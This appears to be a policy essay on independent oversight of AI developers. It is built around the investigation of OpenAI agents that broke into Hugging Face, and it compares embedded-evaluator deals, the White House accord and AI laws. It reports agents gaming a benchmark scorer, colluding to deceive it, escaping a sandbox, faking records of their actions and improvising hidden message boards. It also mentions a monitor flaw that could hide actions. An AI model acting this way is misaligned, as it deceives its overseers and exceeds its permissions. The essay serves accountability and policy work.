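OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation in detail.

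| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | OpenAI | OpenAI invited the two organisations |
| Period covered | May to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Time for the work | About five weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with nine researchers |
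| Subject | The break-in, the earlier warnings, the response and the repairs | What the agents did and how they reasoned |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact anything not already public |

As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work.

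The outside reviewers assessed the agents, while OpenAI reviewed its own conduct. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the most damaging facts about that conduct, such as the decision on 27 June, in its own report. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report in advance and had no mandate to confirm it. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate key findings while assisting OpenAI's lawyers, which is a different job from reporting to the public.

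The reports also explain the attack somewhat differently. According to OpenAI, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Mistakes in the benchmark had made some tasks impossible, and agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they could produce the answer that counted as a pass, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, a check that OpenAI had apparently never switched on. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, therefore worked together to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

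Hiding the answers more carefully would help prevent a repeat if the agents were trying to steal them, but not if the agents already had the answers and were trying to fool the grader.

### How good was the evidence?

The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They depended on what OpenAI gave them, which at first was about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

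To check whether their collection was complete enough, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An outsider who cannot search the records can run a similar check if the developer provides two sets of evidence that should match.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent altering its records afterwards, but they could not rule it out.

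Another weakness was that nobody could read so much text in six days, so the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these assistants described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. A second assistant, asked to check the description, replied that it was perhaps too harsh. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. A rival company's model might not have had the same bias, but using one would presumably have meant showing OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

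Several staff researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, before the period the investigators had agreed to study.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and a law to require this if companies would not volunteer. The best defence of the narrow inquiry is that it was quick. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could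 take weeks or months. The agreement covered only a fast report on the agents, though a slower one on the company could have followed.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations are unproven, but the state may get some of the missing answers through the lawsuit, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that a reviewer invited by the company can only request.

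### Inside Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard Accenture should not qualify, however honest its staff are, because a harsh report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for funding, access and reporting.

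In October Anthropic reached a much stronger agreement with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's reports and can request deletions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

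Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October.

METR has already published one study based on deep access to Anthropic, about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Outside evaluators should be free to say such things about a company that gives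 them access, as METR was in this case.

The study tested METR's freedom less than it might seem, because Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The company also redacted some key findings, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, so readers cannot check METR's statement that it saw no clear obstacle. The study began before the October agreement, since METR's staff had been at work for months, and it is unclear whether the new terms would have allowed the same redactions.

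### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI had tried embedding on a small scale before either promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside the company to examine the system that monitors its AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had someone accompany them and kept their devices on the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

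On 16 November the company announced its first full round, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors with different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities.
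- Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A second stage of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing.

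The publication terms vary just as much. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Transluce, by contrast, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

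Apollo may publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' statements are published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics think the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak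 to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI admits that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

thezvi notes another gap: none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This was also the main gap in the Hugging Face inquiry, and with different terms an embedded team could have filled it. A team with the freedom to read internal messages in June might have seen the argument about whether to stop the test, if there was one.

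A dispute in October makes the limits on conversation look worse. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear would leave evaluators less informed even if the dismissals were justified.

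### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

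Under the accord, an outside auditor must assess whether the controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor at OpenAI in June would have had to conclude that they were not, because agents were getting out of a sandbox meant to hold them. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the controls are strong enough, though controls can work as intended and still be too weak.

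According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies choose their own auditors and will meet to agree on standards. The four promises cover sending the findings to the board but do not cover publishing them. The board committee could be useful because directors can overrule a chief executive, while an evaluator can only advise one. It would be more useful if the evaluators could write to the directors without going through management.

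### What legislation adds

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. If the audits are mandatory, a developer cannot end them after an unfavorable report, though it may still be able to choose a more lenient auditor. Annual audits are better suited to reviewing a company's procedures than its models, which can change within days.

California's legislature considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. State approval would have kept out the least qualified certifiers, but developers could still have shopped around among the approved ones, which was the weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people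 report auditors' misconduct to that agency.

The European Union gives a public authority the strongest powers. Developers may sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, qualified independent outsiders must evaluate the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches early and finds nobody suitable. The developer chooses the evaluators, whose reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The code requires a public summary only if necessary.

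The Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts independent of every AI provider to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

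| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they can see | Who receives the findings | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly what an employee sees | The public, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the team | Selected models, records and staff | The public, with wider redactions | OpenAI |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board | The developer |
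| EU code of practice | The developer | Enough for a proper evaluation | The AI Office | The developer, subject to the Commission |
| Commission's own evaluation | The Commission | Whatever it demands, including source code | The Commission | The Commission |

The last row is the only one in which someone other than the developer chooses the outsiders and the authority that receives their findings can act on them. But the experts only advise the Commission and have no veto, and the Commission will usually be looking at a model already on sale. The Hugging Face break-in involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and rules written for products may not cover the tests that come before them.

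### Scarce auditors, secrets and money

METR provided two of the three Hugging Face investigators, has six people at Anthropic, and is assessing OpenAI's largest training run. According to Tom's Guide, it is also investigating Anthropic's testing accidents. This experience helps METR notice what one company does worse than another. But because it reviews both companies, a mistake in its methods could affect the verdict on both, and it would lose much of its access if it quarrelled publicly with either.

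Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic. They will have the same access as employees and therefore as much to read, and they will also have to design their own tests. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors regulators keep inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice.

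A small team can learn a good deal about common problems by sampling, as the investigators did with their 100 messages, but it will probably miss rare ones. If one transcript in 1,000 records something dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.999^100). Krell sensibly suggests that the number of embedded staff should grow with the models' abilities, but new staff would need training first.

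Secrecy constrains outside audits, but it does not fully determine their terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar secrets to protect, yet Anthropic gives METR laptops and encourages staff to talk, while OpenAI pre-approves conversations. Unless OpenAI's secrets are much harder to protect, most of this difference is a choice. Clearer rules about what counts as a secret would help both companies and auditors. Anthropic's short list of categories, for example, gives METR a definite basis for disputing deletions.

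Outside audits also need funding. To finish the Hugging Face investigation, METR needed OpenAI to provide free computing and to raise the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An evaluator that accepts no money can therefore still depend on the developer for the resources to do its work. A common fund that bought computing for evaluators would reduce this dependence, though the developer would still have to provide access to its unreleased models.

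Critics quoted by CNBC compare the present system to letting the biggest banks write the rules for preventing a financial crisis. The companies can answer that they know the systems best and that nobody else had written usable standards. The accord itself states that it may later make sense to turn its promises into law. Other businesses also have a stake in the rules. In *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, 2026), Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation.
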